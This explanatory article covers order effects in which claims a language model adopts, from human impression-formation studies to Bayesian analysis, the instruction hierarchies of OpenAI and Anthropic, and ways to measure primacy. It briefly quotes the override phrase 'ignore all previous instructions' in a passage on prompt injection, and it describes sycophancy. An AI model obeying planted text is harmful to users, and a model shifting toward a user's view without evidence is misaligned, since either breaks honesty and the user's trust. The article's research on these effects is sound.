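# Primacy effects in whose views and claims a language model adopts

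## What primacy means, and what human experiments found

People use language models to settle questions on which their sources disagree, and the answer can depend on which source appears first. Suppose a landlord and a tenant both write to a model about a broken boiler. The landlord blames the tenant for tampering with it, and the tenant replies that it was faulty from the start. When a third person asks who should pay for the repair, the model names the tenant. That person then swaps the two messages without changing the wording, and the model names the landlord. Both answers favor whoever wrote first. Psychologists call this pattern a primacy effect, and they studied it in people for decades before anyone looked for it in machines. Sometimes people and models show the opposite pattern and favor the last speaker.

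Software joins the two messages into one sequence of tokens, which are short units of text, often a word or part of a word. One claim therefore has to come first, even if both deserve equal standing. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next words. It often opens with a system prompt, in which the developer of a service sets out the model's role and rules. Conversation turns, which are the alternating messages of user and model, come next, along with any documents the user has pasted in. Most current models use a causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

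At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the choice is between "landlord" and "tenant", the probability it gives each word is that word's answer probability. These probabilities can show an effect of order even when the final verdict stays the same. For example, swapping the order might lower the probability of "tenant" from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, but the verdict would still be "tenant".

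Primacy and recency, as used here, concern the order of material within a trained model's context. The order of a model's training data may also have lasting effects, but that is a separate subject.

### Order effects and anchoring

An order effect is a change in a model's output caused only by rearranging the same material. It need not favour any particular position. For example, a model that reads three witness statements might change its verdict when two of them are swapped, yet show no consistent preference for early or late statements across many cases. A primacy effect is an order effect in which material has more influence when it comes earlier, as in the boiler example. A recency effect is one in which material has more influence when it comes later, so the model would have sided with whichever of the tenant and landlord wrote last.

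Anchoring is the pull of an initial value, answer or claim on a later judgement, and an experiment can show it without varying the order of presentation. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. They then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 per cent among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. The experiment shows that an irrelevant number influences judgement. Since every subject saw the number first, it doesn't show whether the same number would have had less influence if it had come later.

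Another experiment from the same 1974 article does vary the order. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Some saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and others saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the true 40,320. Anchoring produces a primacy effect here because students can multiply only the first few numbers in five seconds and must guess the rest from there, so starting with large numbers leads to a larger guess.

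Researchers still disagree about why anchors influence estimates. The traditional account is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, accept that estimates lean towards the anchor but report no evidence that people move in one direction away from it. A rival account is that the anchor brings to mind knowledge that agrees with it.

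### Remembering, choosing and adopting

The word "primacy" also covers several kinds of behaviour that can occur separately. One involves memory, where people recall the first items of a list better than the middle ones. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* introduces the term in this sense. Another involves choice, where Canic and Pachur (2014) note in *Serial-position effects in preference construction* that people like options from the beginning or end of a sequence better than options from the middle. Their computer simulations traced the early advantage to inertia, the tendency to stay with the current favourite as new options arrive. The advantage became sizeable only when the sequence was fairly short or the inertia rather strong.

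Adopting a claim is different from both. A model might restate the landlord's and the tenant's accounts equally well and still treat the earlier one as true. It might also answer "A" whenever a question has two lettered answers, whichever party the letter stands for, out of a habit about lists that is unrelated to what either party wrote. Textbooks often blur these differences. For example, LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* says that early items influence an impression more, then in the next sentence defines the effect as early items being easier to remember.

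People can show an order effect in memory without showing the same effect in judgement, or the reverse. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025), participants saw 24 episodes in which a possible cause and its effect were each present or absent. The cause worked in one half of the episodes and did nothing in the other half. When the episodes came in quick succession, participants remembered the early and late ones better than the middle ones, but their judgements of the cause's strength did not favour early or late evidence. When the episodes came one a day, the memory advantage for late episodes disappeared, but the judgements gave somewhat more weight to recent evidence. Memory for individual episodes therefore cannot be the main source of the judgements. By the same reasoning, testing what a language model can retrieve from its context is a poor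 substitute for testing which claim it adopts.

### Asch's word lists

The best-known evidence that early information shapes a judgement comes from Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*. Solomon Asch, a social psychologist, read short lists of traits to college students, told them that the traits belonged to one person, and asked for a brief sketch of that person. He left about five seconds between words and read each list twice. In his main experiment on order, 34 students heard this list:

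*intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious*

Another 24 heard the same words in reverse:

*envious, stubborn, critical, impulsive, industrious, intelligent*

Most students who heard "intelligent" first described an able person with some shortcomings, while most who heard "envious" first described someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. One student in the second group wrote that he "allows his bad points to cover up his good ones". Students also tended to take the words in the middle, "impulsive" and "critical", in a good sense after the favourable opening and in a bad sense after the unfavourable one.

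Asch concluded that the opening words set up a direction, a rough first view of the person, and that the listener fits later words to it. He distinguished this from the primacy that Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century memory researcher, had found in list learning. He thought the effect depended more on how the content of the early words related to that of the later ones than on the words' position in time.

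He tested the idea by splitting the favourable-first list in half. A new group of 52 students heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive" and "critical, stubborn, envious" as descriptions of two different people, and only then learned that both described the same person. Of these, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, typically because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. Among 24 students who heard all six words as one list, 9 reported difficulty and only 2 mentioned contradiction. Students could fit "envious" into an impression they were already forming more easily than they could combine two impressions they had formed separately.

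Even in Asch's own data, the effect was not universal. When 24 students heard the unfavourable-first list and then the favourable-first one, 14 said that their impression had changed and 10 said that it had not. Some of those ten said they had waited for the whole list before deciding. Another pair of lists, with the dubious trait "evasive" at one end, gave a weaker result. Some students who heard "evasive" last gave it little weight or ignored it, which is primacy, but for others it overturned everything before it, which is recency. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's design for three chatbots and found that the direction of the effect also varied, depending on the model and the format of the task.

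### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the model in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, a person who gives an estimate after each new item starts from their current belief and adjusts it according to how strongly the item confirms or disconfirms that belief.

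The size of the adjustment depends on where the belief already stands. The stronger it is, the more a piece of negative evidence cuts it and the less a piece of positive evidence adds, in the summary by Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. For tasks in which each item counts for or against a hypothesis, with belief and strength of evidence both on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is:

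- Evidence for: new belief = old belief + β × (1 − old belief) × strength
- Evidence against: new belief = old belief − α × old belief × strength

The constants α and β, also between 0 and 1, stand for a person's sensitivity to opposing and supporting evidence.

Suppose someone starts at 0.5 on the claim that the tenant broke the boiler, with both constants at 1 and each message at strength 0.5. If the landlord's message comes first, belief rises to 0.75, and the tenant's reply then halves it to 0.375. If the tenant's message comes first, belief falls to 0.25, and the landlord's message then closes half the distance to certainty, raising it to 0.625. In both orders, the final belief favors whoever spoke last, because each message moves belief further when it follows the opposing message.

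The two final beliefs differ by 0.25. For items on opposite sides, this gap always equals α × β × the product of their strengths, wherever belief starts, so two strong items should produce more recency than two weak ones. If both items point the same way, there is no gap, because each supporting item removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt and multiplying the fractions in either order gives the same result.

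Hogarth and Einhorn propose that when a person hears all the evidence and judges once at the end, the early material supplies the starting point and the rest enters as a single combined adjustment. If that adjustment is too small, the early material keeps too much influence. Qiao and Lagnado describe the model's predictions in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*. For short and simple tasks, the model predicts recency when people judge after each item and primacy when they judge once at the end. Asch's experiment fits the second case, since participants wrote one sketch after hearing all six adjectives. For complex tasks such as legal cases, the model predicts recency either way, because holding all the evidence in mind is too demanding and people fall back on updating as they go. Researchers have since looked for the same effect of judgment timing in language models.

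Experiments on people support the step-by-step half of the theory well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency with conflicting evidence. The effect was stronger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as expected from the product of the two strengths, and training in the task did not remove it. Practice did not remove it either in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), where participants learned to classify aircraft as hostile or commercial from two uncertain clues, over repeated trials with feedback.

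The model's predictions for a single judgement at the end have less support. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Participants who judged after every piece showed a clear recency effect, putting the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Participants who read each side's evidence as a whole before judging showed no order effect, although the model predicts recency for a task this complex. However, this group also gave a judgement between the two sides, so the study did not strictly test a single final judgement. A follow-up analysed data from 93 people, who judged the opening side piece by piece and the closing side as a whole, and also found no order effect. The recency effect therefore seems to have depended on participants judging the closing side's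 evidence one piece at a time.

Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a body of evidence as a whole may form it into a coherent story, in which the causal links between events matter more than the order in which they heard about them. Of the older mock-trial studies they review, some found primacy and others found recency. In their survey of research on causal learning, Rottman and Zhang find that repeated judgements tend to produce recency, while a single final judgement tends to produce either primacy or a plain average. This is broadly what Hogarth and Einhorn would expect.

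### Later tests of first impressions

Asch's groups were small, but the primacy effect for word lists has been replicated in much larger studies. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, ran five experiments with 2,882 participants and found a small primacy effect. Sullivan also tested whether the effect arises because listeners assume that a speaker puts the most important thing first, which would make it reasonable to give the first word extra weight. If so, the effect should weaken when participants are told that a computer ordered the list at random rather than that a person compiled it. Sullivan found no evidence that it did. *Matters Order* (2019) reports a strong primacy effect among nearly 900 people on tests of implicit attitudes, which infer a person's evaluation indirectly instead of asking for it.

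FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two mixed outcomes and one failure for Asch's article. The failure concerns a different sense of primacy, the "primacy-of-warmth" effect, which is the idea that "warm" and "cold" dominate an impression wherever they appear in the list of traits. Of the three replications, only Sullivan's tested order.

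*There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) poses a serious challenge to primacy, using behaviour instead of adjectives. In the study, 1,395 people judged 200 others from video recordings of them in ten situations. The researchers had expected primacy and registered their analyses in advance, but they found none. Judgements from later situations were more closely tied to the overall impression than those from earlier ones. The change of material may partly explain why the result differs from those of the adjective studies. "Critical" can be praise or blame, depending partly on the words before it. An early impression probably has less effect on how people interpret later evidence when that evidence is a recording of someone's behaviour.

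## When the order of claims should matter

A primacy effect is a fault only if the order should not have mattered. In the boiler dispute, it seems obvious that it shouldn't, because the person who swapped the two messages learned nothing new about the boiler. This intuition rests on two premises: a rational judge bases a conclusion on all the available statements, and their order carries no information about the question. If both are true, the judge should reach the same conclusion in every order.

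The requirement to use the whole set is hard to reject. A person with limited time or memory may have to neglect part of it, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did in the multiplication task, but the resulting estimate is still poor.

The claim that order carries no information is much more open to doubt. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows exactly what it requires. Let the odds on a claim be the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

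Odds given the statements and their order = odds given the statements alone × (probability of this order if the claim is true ÷ probability of this order if it is false)

Both probabilities in the brackets take the content of the statements as given. If a coin toss decides which message comes first, the probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the order doesn't affect the odds. But if the party in the right complains first in 60 per cent of disputes over repairs, whatever the messages contain, then complaining first multiplies a party's odds of being right by 60/40, or 1.5. A judge who knows this should lean slightly towards the first complainant. This reasoning applies to the order in which the two parties complained, not the order in which a third person later pasted their messages into a chat window, which is usually arbitrary.

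### A worked example

For example, a judge starts at even odds on a claim and reads two reports. One favours the claim 4 to 1, meaning that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The other opposes the claim 2 to 1. The reports are independent in the sense that, if we already knew whether the claim was true, reading one would not help us predict the other. The judge can therefore multiply the odds by 4 and divide by 2, in either order, to reach 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 per cent.

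Another judge might give whichever report comes second only half its proper weight in log-odds, which means taking the square root of its ratio. If the favourable report comes first, the odds are 4 ÷ √2, about 2.8 to 1, or 74 per cent. If the opposing report comes first, the odds are ½ × √4, or even, which is 50 per cent. The table compares this judge with some others.

| How the judge weighs the reports | Favourable report first | Opposing report first |
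|---|---|---|
| Full weight to both | 67% | 67% |
| Half weight to the later report | 74% | 50% |
| Half weight to the earlier report | 50% | 74% |
| Half weight to the opposing report | 74% | 74% |
| Half weight to both | 59% | 59% |

An experimenter who tried only one order and saw 74 per cent could not tell whether the judge neglected the opposing report because it came later or would have neglected it in any position. Some tests work with a single order, such as the Martingale Score (covered in the next section), which checks whether a model's starting belief predicts how it will revise that belief.

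The table also shows that a judge can be consistent across orders and still be wrong. A judge who gives both reports half weight reaches 59 per cent in either order, which is too low. Averaging the two answers of the judge who neglects later reports gives 62 per cent, which does not depend on the order but is also too low.

Neglect of the later report can affect the answer even when both reports support the claim. If one favoured it 4 to 1 and the other 2 to 1, the correct answer would be 89 per cent, but the same judge would reach 85 per cent with the stronger report first and 80 per cent with the weaker one first. Hogarth and Einhorn's rule would give the same answer in either order here.

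### Cases in which order carries information

Corrections are the clearest case. Suppose the author of the favourable report withdraws it, having tested the wrong sample. Only the opposing report still counts, so the odds fall to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent. A model that kept half the weight of the withdrawn report would stay at 50 per cent. A model should drop the withdrawn claim and anything it inferred from it. If a different author disputes the first report, the model should weigh that as further evidence instead of discarding the report. A text labelled as a correction may also come from someone with no standing to correct the report, so the label alone is not a reason to drop the claim.

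When updates are dated, how much weight each one deserves depends on the question. Suppose an inspector found a boiler's valve sound in March and cracked in October. The October report should settle whether the boiler needs a new valve now, but the March report matters more to whether the valve was already cracked when the tenant moved in that April. The model should go by the dates and give the same answer whichever report the user pastes first. If the reports have no dates, their order is at most a weak clue to their age, and the model should ask or state what it is assuming.

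A user can change their mind about what they want or about a fact. If a user asks for a table at seven and then at eight, a good model should book the table for eight. If a user first blames the tenant for a broken boiler and then blames the landlord without giving a reason, the change adds almost no evidence about who is at fault. The model should acknowledge the new opinion but keep its own assessment. If the user does give a reason, the model should weigh it as it would have at the start of the conversation. Moving towards the user's latest view without a reason is sycophancy, which means giving a user's stated view more support than the evidence warrants.

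Search engines usually put the results they rate most relevant at the top, but a relevant page can be false, and a page can rank highly because its owner has worked to get it there. A high rank is still a sensible reason to read a page early. Once a model has read the page, it can judge the relevance directly, so the rank should add little unless the search engine also takes reliability into account. This complicates experiments that shuffle documents but present them to the model as ranked search results, because a mild preference for the top document may be a reasonable response to the false ranking.

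Claims are harder to weigh when the second speaker has heard the first. Two independent reports that each favour a claim 4 to 1 raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, so a judge can be right to give the later statement less weight, or none. But a second speaker who has heard the case for a claim and still rejects it may know of a flaw in it. If the tenant has read the landlord's accusation and does not answer it, that silence may be evidence that the accusation is true, whereas the landlord could not have answered a reply that did not yet exist. A model should work out who had heard whom and what each speaker knew independently. If the text makes that clear, for example with times on the messages, the order in which someone pastes them should still make no difference.

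### Claims and instructions

Instructions need different treatment from claims, because the weight a claim deserves depends on the evidence for it, while the weight an instruction deserves depends on who gave it and whether it still stands. For claims, Askell and Carlsmith ask for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models. That standard doesn't help a model choose between "reply in French" and "reply in English". If a user gives both instructions, the later one normally shows what the user now wants, so a model that changes language when the two swap places is behaving correctly.

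OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published explicit rules for such conflicts. As OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, instructions can come from the company, from developers and from users, and a "chain of command" determines which of them apply. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) sets out these levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

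- root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
- system rules and messages, which come from OpenAI
- developer messages
- user messages
- guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override

OpenAI wants the order of conflicting instructions to matter only when they have the same level of authority. A developer's instruction overrides a user's, whichever comes first. Between two user messages, the earlier instruction no longer applies if it is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level". When a model cannot tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject, it should assume, where plausible, that the earlier context is still relevant, using cues such as the time between messages. If two root principles, which have the highest authority, conflict, the model should default to inaction rather than follow the later one.

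OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes an updated chain of command and a new subsection on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". In Mowshowitz's summary, under the new guidance, the model should adjust to a user's history without letting it override the details of a request.

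Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also ranks instructions by their source. Operators are the businesses that build services on Claude and usually write the system prompt. When their goals truly conflict with those of users, the document directs Claude to lean towards the operator, with exceptions such as cases where this would mean actively harming users or keeping them from help they urgently need.

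One of its examples separates an instruction's authority from its position. An operator's system prompt allows Claude to swear, and a later user message contains an instruction not to, supposedly from the operator. Claude can follow the later instruction without checking who wrote it, because it would accept that request from a user anyway. If text of unknown origin were instead meant to unlock behaviour that only an operator can permit, Anthropic would want Claude to be wary and give it no more than user-level trust.

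Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in a shared email, document or search result as information rather than commands. OpenAI gives no authority by default to quoted text, tool outputs or the model's own earlier messages. Under both policies, "ignore all previous instructions" at the end of a web page has no extra authority because the model reads it last.

These rules matter for interpreting experiments. A system prompt usually comes first and also outranks what follows, so a model that follows it over a later user message may be responding to its rank rather than its position. To find a primacy effect, researchers have to compare messages of equal rank and check that the model received all of the text. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, so an early message may have no influence because it is missing.

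Following the latest instruction also has limits. A language learner might begin with "Speak only French to me, even if I beg for English", and beg for English ten minutes later. The learner meant the first message to govern the second, so a good model should stay in French unless the learner has clearly abandoned the exercise. A later section covers experiments on whether models keep early roles for too long or drop them too soon.

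A system prompt can contain claims as well as instructions, and its rank does not make those claims true. An operator usually knows its own refund policy but has no special authority on history. Still, background from an operator can be good evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a system prompt stating that Claude is working with medical teams in intensive care. This makes it more plausible that a user asking about overdoses is a nurse, so Claude should be more willing to answer. The earlier statement should affect how Claude reads the later one because of its content and source, not its position.

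### A test for calling primacy a fault

A primacy effect counts as a fault when it meets four conditions:

1. The model is judging what is true or what the evidence supports, rather than deciding which instruction to follow.
2. Rearranging the statements leaves the meaning, source, date and authority of each one unchanged.
3. The model has no good reason to treat position as a sign of truth, age or reliability.
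4. With each statement tried in each position, the earlier one gains more often than chance variation between runs would explain.

The third condition is the hardest to establish, because a model may have learned reasonable expectations about how people arrange text. Researchers can address this by telling the model that a coin toss set the order, much as Sullivan told some participants that a computer had shuffled the words. If the model still prefers the earlier statement, it cannot be relying on a sensible assumption about the author's choice of order. If the preference disappears, the model was probably using position as a clue, and researchers would still need to determine whether position was a good clue.

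The boiler example needs changes to be a fair test. The tenant's message is a reply, so moving it to the front puts an answer before the accusation it answers. In a fair version, each party would write an account without seeing the other's, and the model would be told that the order is random. If the model still blamed whichever party's account came second, over repeated runs, the model would be at fault.

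## How to measure an order effect

A single swap can mislead, even in the fair version of the boiler test. Suppose the model blames the tenant in one order and the landlord in the other. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the verdict might have changed even if the tester had sent the same prompt twice. The model may also prefer some answer words or types of source to others. If the account that blames the tenant always comes first, a habit of answering "tenant" looks like primacy. So does a preference for official sources if the first account is always headed "Official report".

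The template (the fixed wording around the claims) can matter as much as the claims. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose between pairs of answers, and the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) used the same model to compare summaries. The model chose the same position before and after a swap in 300 comparisons, and in 273 of those it chose the last position. The two tests differed in both material and wording, so we can't tell which caused the different results, but a tester who used only one set-up would have been wrong about the other.

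### Flip rate, first-position advantage and log-odds shift

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which reversing the order changes the model's answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early test of models as judges of other models' answers, instead reports the share of verdicts that stay the same after a swap. Testers should compare the content of the answers, not their letters, because a model that answers "A" in both orders has picked a different option each time.

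With three or more items, there are more than two possible orders, and a case counts as a flip if any order produces a different answer. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tried six orders per question on 18 models that accept both images and text. The lowest average flip rate was 13.4 per cent, for Google's Gemini-Pro 3.1. Trying more orders can raise the flip rate but cannot lower it, so comparing this figure with one from a two-order test is unfair.

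Unlike a flip rate, the first-position advantage shows the direction of an order effect. It is the rate at which a model adopts a claim when it comes first, minus the rate at which it adopts the same claim when it comes second. A positive value means primacy and a negative value means recency.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, show why both measures are necessary. They gave six models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Reversing the documents changed about 25 per cent of the answers from both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. But putting the correct document first raised Llama's accuracy by 9.0 percentage points and Phi-4's by 19.3. The two models were equally unstable, but Phi-4 leaned much more heavily towards the first document. For two competing claims, the measures fit together like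 this:

First-position advantage = flip rate × (share of flips that favour the first claim − share that favour the second)

About 68 per cent of Llama's flips favoured the first document, which gives 0.25 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.09. For Phi-4 the share was about 88 per cent, which gives 0.19.

Park and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for multiple-choice tests in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. A common bias score measures how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the letters. If every option appears equally often in every position, the score is exactly the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the questions that flip. A model with frequent, nearly balanced flips can therefore get the same score as one with rare, lopsided flips. One factor can also change without the other. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model had a flip rate near 54 per cent with and without reasoning,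 while a measure of how much its accuracy varied by letter fell from 5.56 to 0.81.

The log-odds shift detects changes in probability that don't change the verdict, which the previous two measures miss. It is the log-odds of the answer a claim supports when the claim comes first, minus the log-odds of that answer when the claim comes second. In the opening section's example, the swap cut the probability of "tenant" from 90 to 60 per cent. The odds fell from 9:1 to 1.5:1 and the log-odds from 2.20 to 0.41, a change of 1.79 nats. A shift of one nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

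To measure the shift directly, a tester needs the model's token probabilities and has to make the model answer without reasoning first, so Han and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of two Qwen models. If the model reasons first, the tester has to run each prompt many times and estimate the probabilities from how often each answer appears.

Whether an answer flips also depends on its average log-odds. If the log-odds average 1.5 across the two orders, position has to shift them by more than 1.5 either way to change the verdict, but if they average 0.1, a shift of just over 0.1 is enough. Consistent with this, Ok and colleagues found that flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two most likely options were close in probability. One exception comes from Han and colleagues, who asked Qwen3-8B whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The model was almost certain that it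 can when the correct document came first and almost certain that it can't when the same document came second, a shift of more than 23 nats in the log-odds.

### Separating order from chance

To find out how many flips are noise, a tester can run each prompt in one fixed order as many times as the main test uses different orders. The share of questions whose answer still changes is the repeat-run baseline. Subtracting it from the flip rate gives the excess due to order.

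The baseline, meaning the share of answers that change when the same prompt is repeated, can be large. On medical questions with several passages of evidence, Paruchuri and colleagues found that reordering the passages changed 20 per cent of Gemini-Pro 3.1's answers, but repeating the prompt unchanged changed 11 per cent. The figures for the cheaper Gemini-Flash 3 were 21 and 15 per cent. Both models ran at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable token. For each model, repetition alone therefore produced more than half as many changes as reordering did. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), by contrast, 493 repeated requests gave the same winner 98.6 per cent of the time, and reversing the pairs changed more than 8 per cent of the answers. Because the baseline varies this much, testers have to measure it for each model and task.

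McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one position more than chance would explain. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) sets out the exact version. Here, let b be the number of questions a model gets right only when the correct document comes first, and c the number it gets right only in the other order. The test ignores questions with the same result in both orders. If order gives neither document an advantage, each remaining question is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did.

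Han and colleagues' figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B got about 157 questions right only when the correct document came first and about 74 only when it came second. If order had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about five times in 100 million. For Qwen3.5-9B the counts were about 62 and 43, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule chance out.

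Noise inflates the flip rate, but it doesn't favour either position, so it is unlikely to make McNemar's test show a false primacy or recency effect. However, the test misses order effects that cancel out. If b and c were both 100, the test would show no primacy or recency, even if order had determined the answer to all 200 questions. Comparing the flip rate with the repeat-run baseline would reveal such effects. Each question should count only once, because running 50 questions 20 times each doesn't produce 1,000 independent pairs.

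### Fitch's four-cell test

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (September 2026), Amanda Fitch of Google separated the effect of position from the effects of word preference and source labels. Fitch gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b model two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two approaches to managing projects, and had the model choose between the words. In the conditions with meaningful labels, one document was labeled as an official guideline and the other as a newer team update.

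Fitch ran each pair of words through four versions of the prompt, called cells, to cover both orders of the documents and both assignments of words to documents. In each cell, e is the log-odds of "Waterfall" against "Agile", so a positive value means the model favours "Waterfall". The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Cell | First document | Second document | e |
|---|---|---|---|
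| 1 | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 1.25 |
| 2 | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.75 |
| 3 | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.25 |
| 4 | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −0.75 |

Four averages separate the influences:

- Word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) ÷ 4
- Source-label effect = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) ÷ 4
- Position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) ÷ 4
- Residual = (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄) ÷ 4

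The source-label formula adds the cells in which the update recommends "Waterfall" and subtracts the others. A constant bias toward the word "Waterfall" raises all four values equally, so it cancels out. The position formula adds the cells in which "Waterfall" comes second and subtracts the others, so a positive result means recency and a negative one means primacy. The residual should be close to zero, and a large one suggests a flaw in the design.

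For the values in the table, the word preference is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and the source-label effect is 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0, in favour of the update. The position effect is (1.25 − 1.75 + 0.25 − 0.75) ÷ 4 = −0.25, which indicates primacy, and the residual is zero. These are half-effects, measured from a neutral midpoint, so moving a word from second place to first raises its log-odds by 0.5. The flip rate is zero because the model chooses the update's word in every cell.

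A tester who ran only some of these cells could reach the opposite conclusion:

- Cell 1 alone suggests recency, because the model prefers the word it read second.
- Exchanging the words but leaving the labels in place gives cells 1 and 3. The second word has an average lead of 0.75, which also looks like recency but comes from the update label.
- Keeping "Waterfall" second and exchanging the labels gives cells 1 and 4. Their average is 0.25 in favour of the second word, this time because of the model's liking for "Waterfall".
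- Swapping the whole documents gives cells 1 and 2. Half the difference between them is −0.25, the correct position effect, but only because the residual is zero. Their average, 1.5, mixes the source-label effect with the word preference.

In pilot runs without counterbalancing, Fitch found that word preference alone produced a swing of 1.58 nats, about six times the position effect in the study's cleanest condition.

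The main study had ten conditions, which differed in the labels, in whether the two documents used identical sentences, and in whether a set phrase such as "is Agile" introduced the answer. Fitch kept 13 of 15 candidate word pairs and read the probabilities directly instead of sampling.

Primacy appeared in all ten conditions, but its average size ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats, even though the disagreement was the same in each. A model with no other reason to prefer either word would give the first one a probability of 54 per cent at the low end of this range and 71 per cent at the high end. In two conditions the effect might have been smaller than 0.15 nats, Fitch's threshold for a trivial effect. Advice to put an important document first has no basis if it assumes that position adds a fixed amount, because the amount depends on the template.

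Fitch also tested whether the model was just copying a repeated phrase. If it was, removing the phrase should have weakened primacy. Removing it instead strengthened primacy by 0.400 nats under neutral labels and made no detectable difference under official labels. Primacy was stronger when the two documents had identical sentences, but the cause is uncertain because those conditions also had fewer possible arrangements to average over. Official labels reduced primacy in both conditions without the repeated phrase, although one of the two reductions could be chance. With the phrase and identical sentences, primacy was stronger under official labels (0.679 nats) than under neutral labels (0.485 nats), so the results don't fully support Fitch's conclusion that official labels consistently reduce primacy.

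In the cleanest condition, the source effect was 1.054 nats in favour of the update and the position effect was 0.265 nats in favour of the first document, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Both the label and the text of each document reflected its source, so the study can't show how much labels and text each contributed to the source effect. The ratio was lower, at about 2.5 to 1, in the matching condition with the repeated phrase.

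The study tested one small model on 13 pairs of English project-management words, using short prompts with two documents and a one-word answer. Its results may not hold for larger models, long contexts or questions of fact, though its design generalises more easily.

### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, December 2025) introduces a measure that requires testing only one order. It relies on a rule about rational belief that probability theorists call the martingale property. Your current belief alone should not predict which way you will revise it. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance, but knows that further thought would usually raise that to 80, should already be at 80.

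The test records a model's belief before and after reasoning about many questions, as probabilities from 0 to 1, and fits a straight line:

Change in belief = constant + M × starting belief + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance of starting belief and change in belief, divided by the variance of starting belief. For a rational reasoner it should be zero on average. A positive score means that the higher a belief starts, the more it tends to rise. For example, if M is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 don't change on average, a belief of 0.8 will tend to rise to 0.83 and a belief of 0.2 will tend to fall to 0.17. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

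They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, on opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, and on whether a conference should accept a research paper. GPT-4o estimated the belief each model expressed at each step of its reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. When each model debated a copy of itself about forecasts, most scores were slightly negative, but none significantly so.

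A model can get a positive score by neglecting evidence, but also by starting with a cautious estimate and rightly becoming more confident. For forecasts, though, He and colleagues found that scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, which suggests a real fault. They did not find this link for papers.

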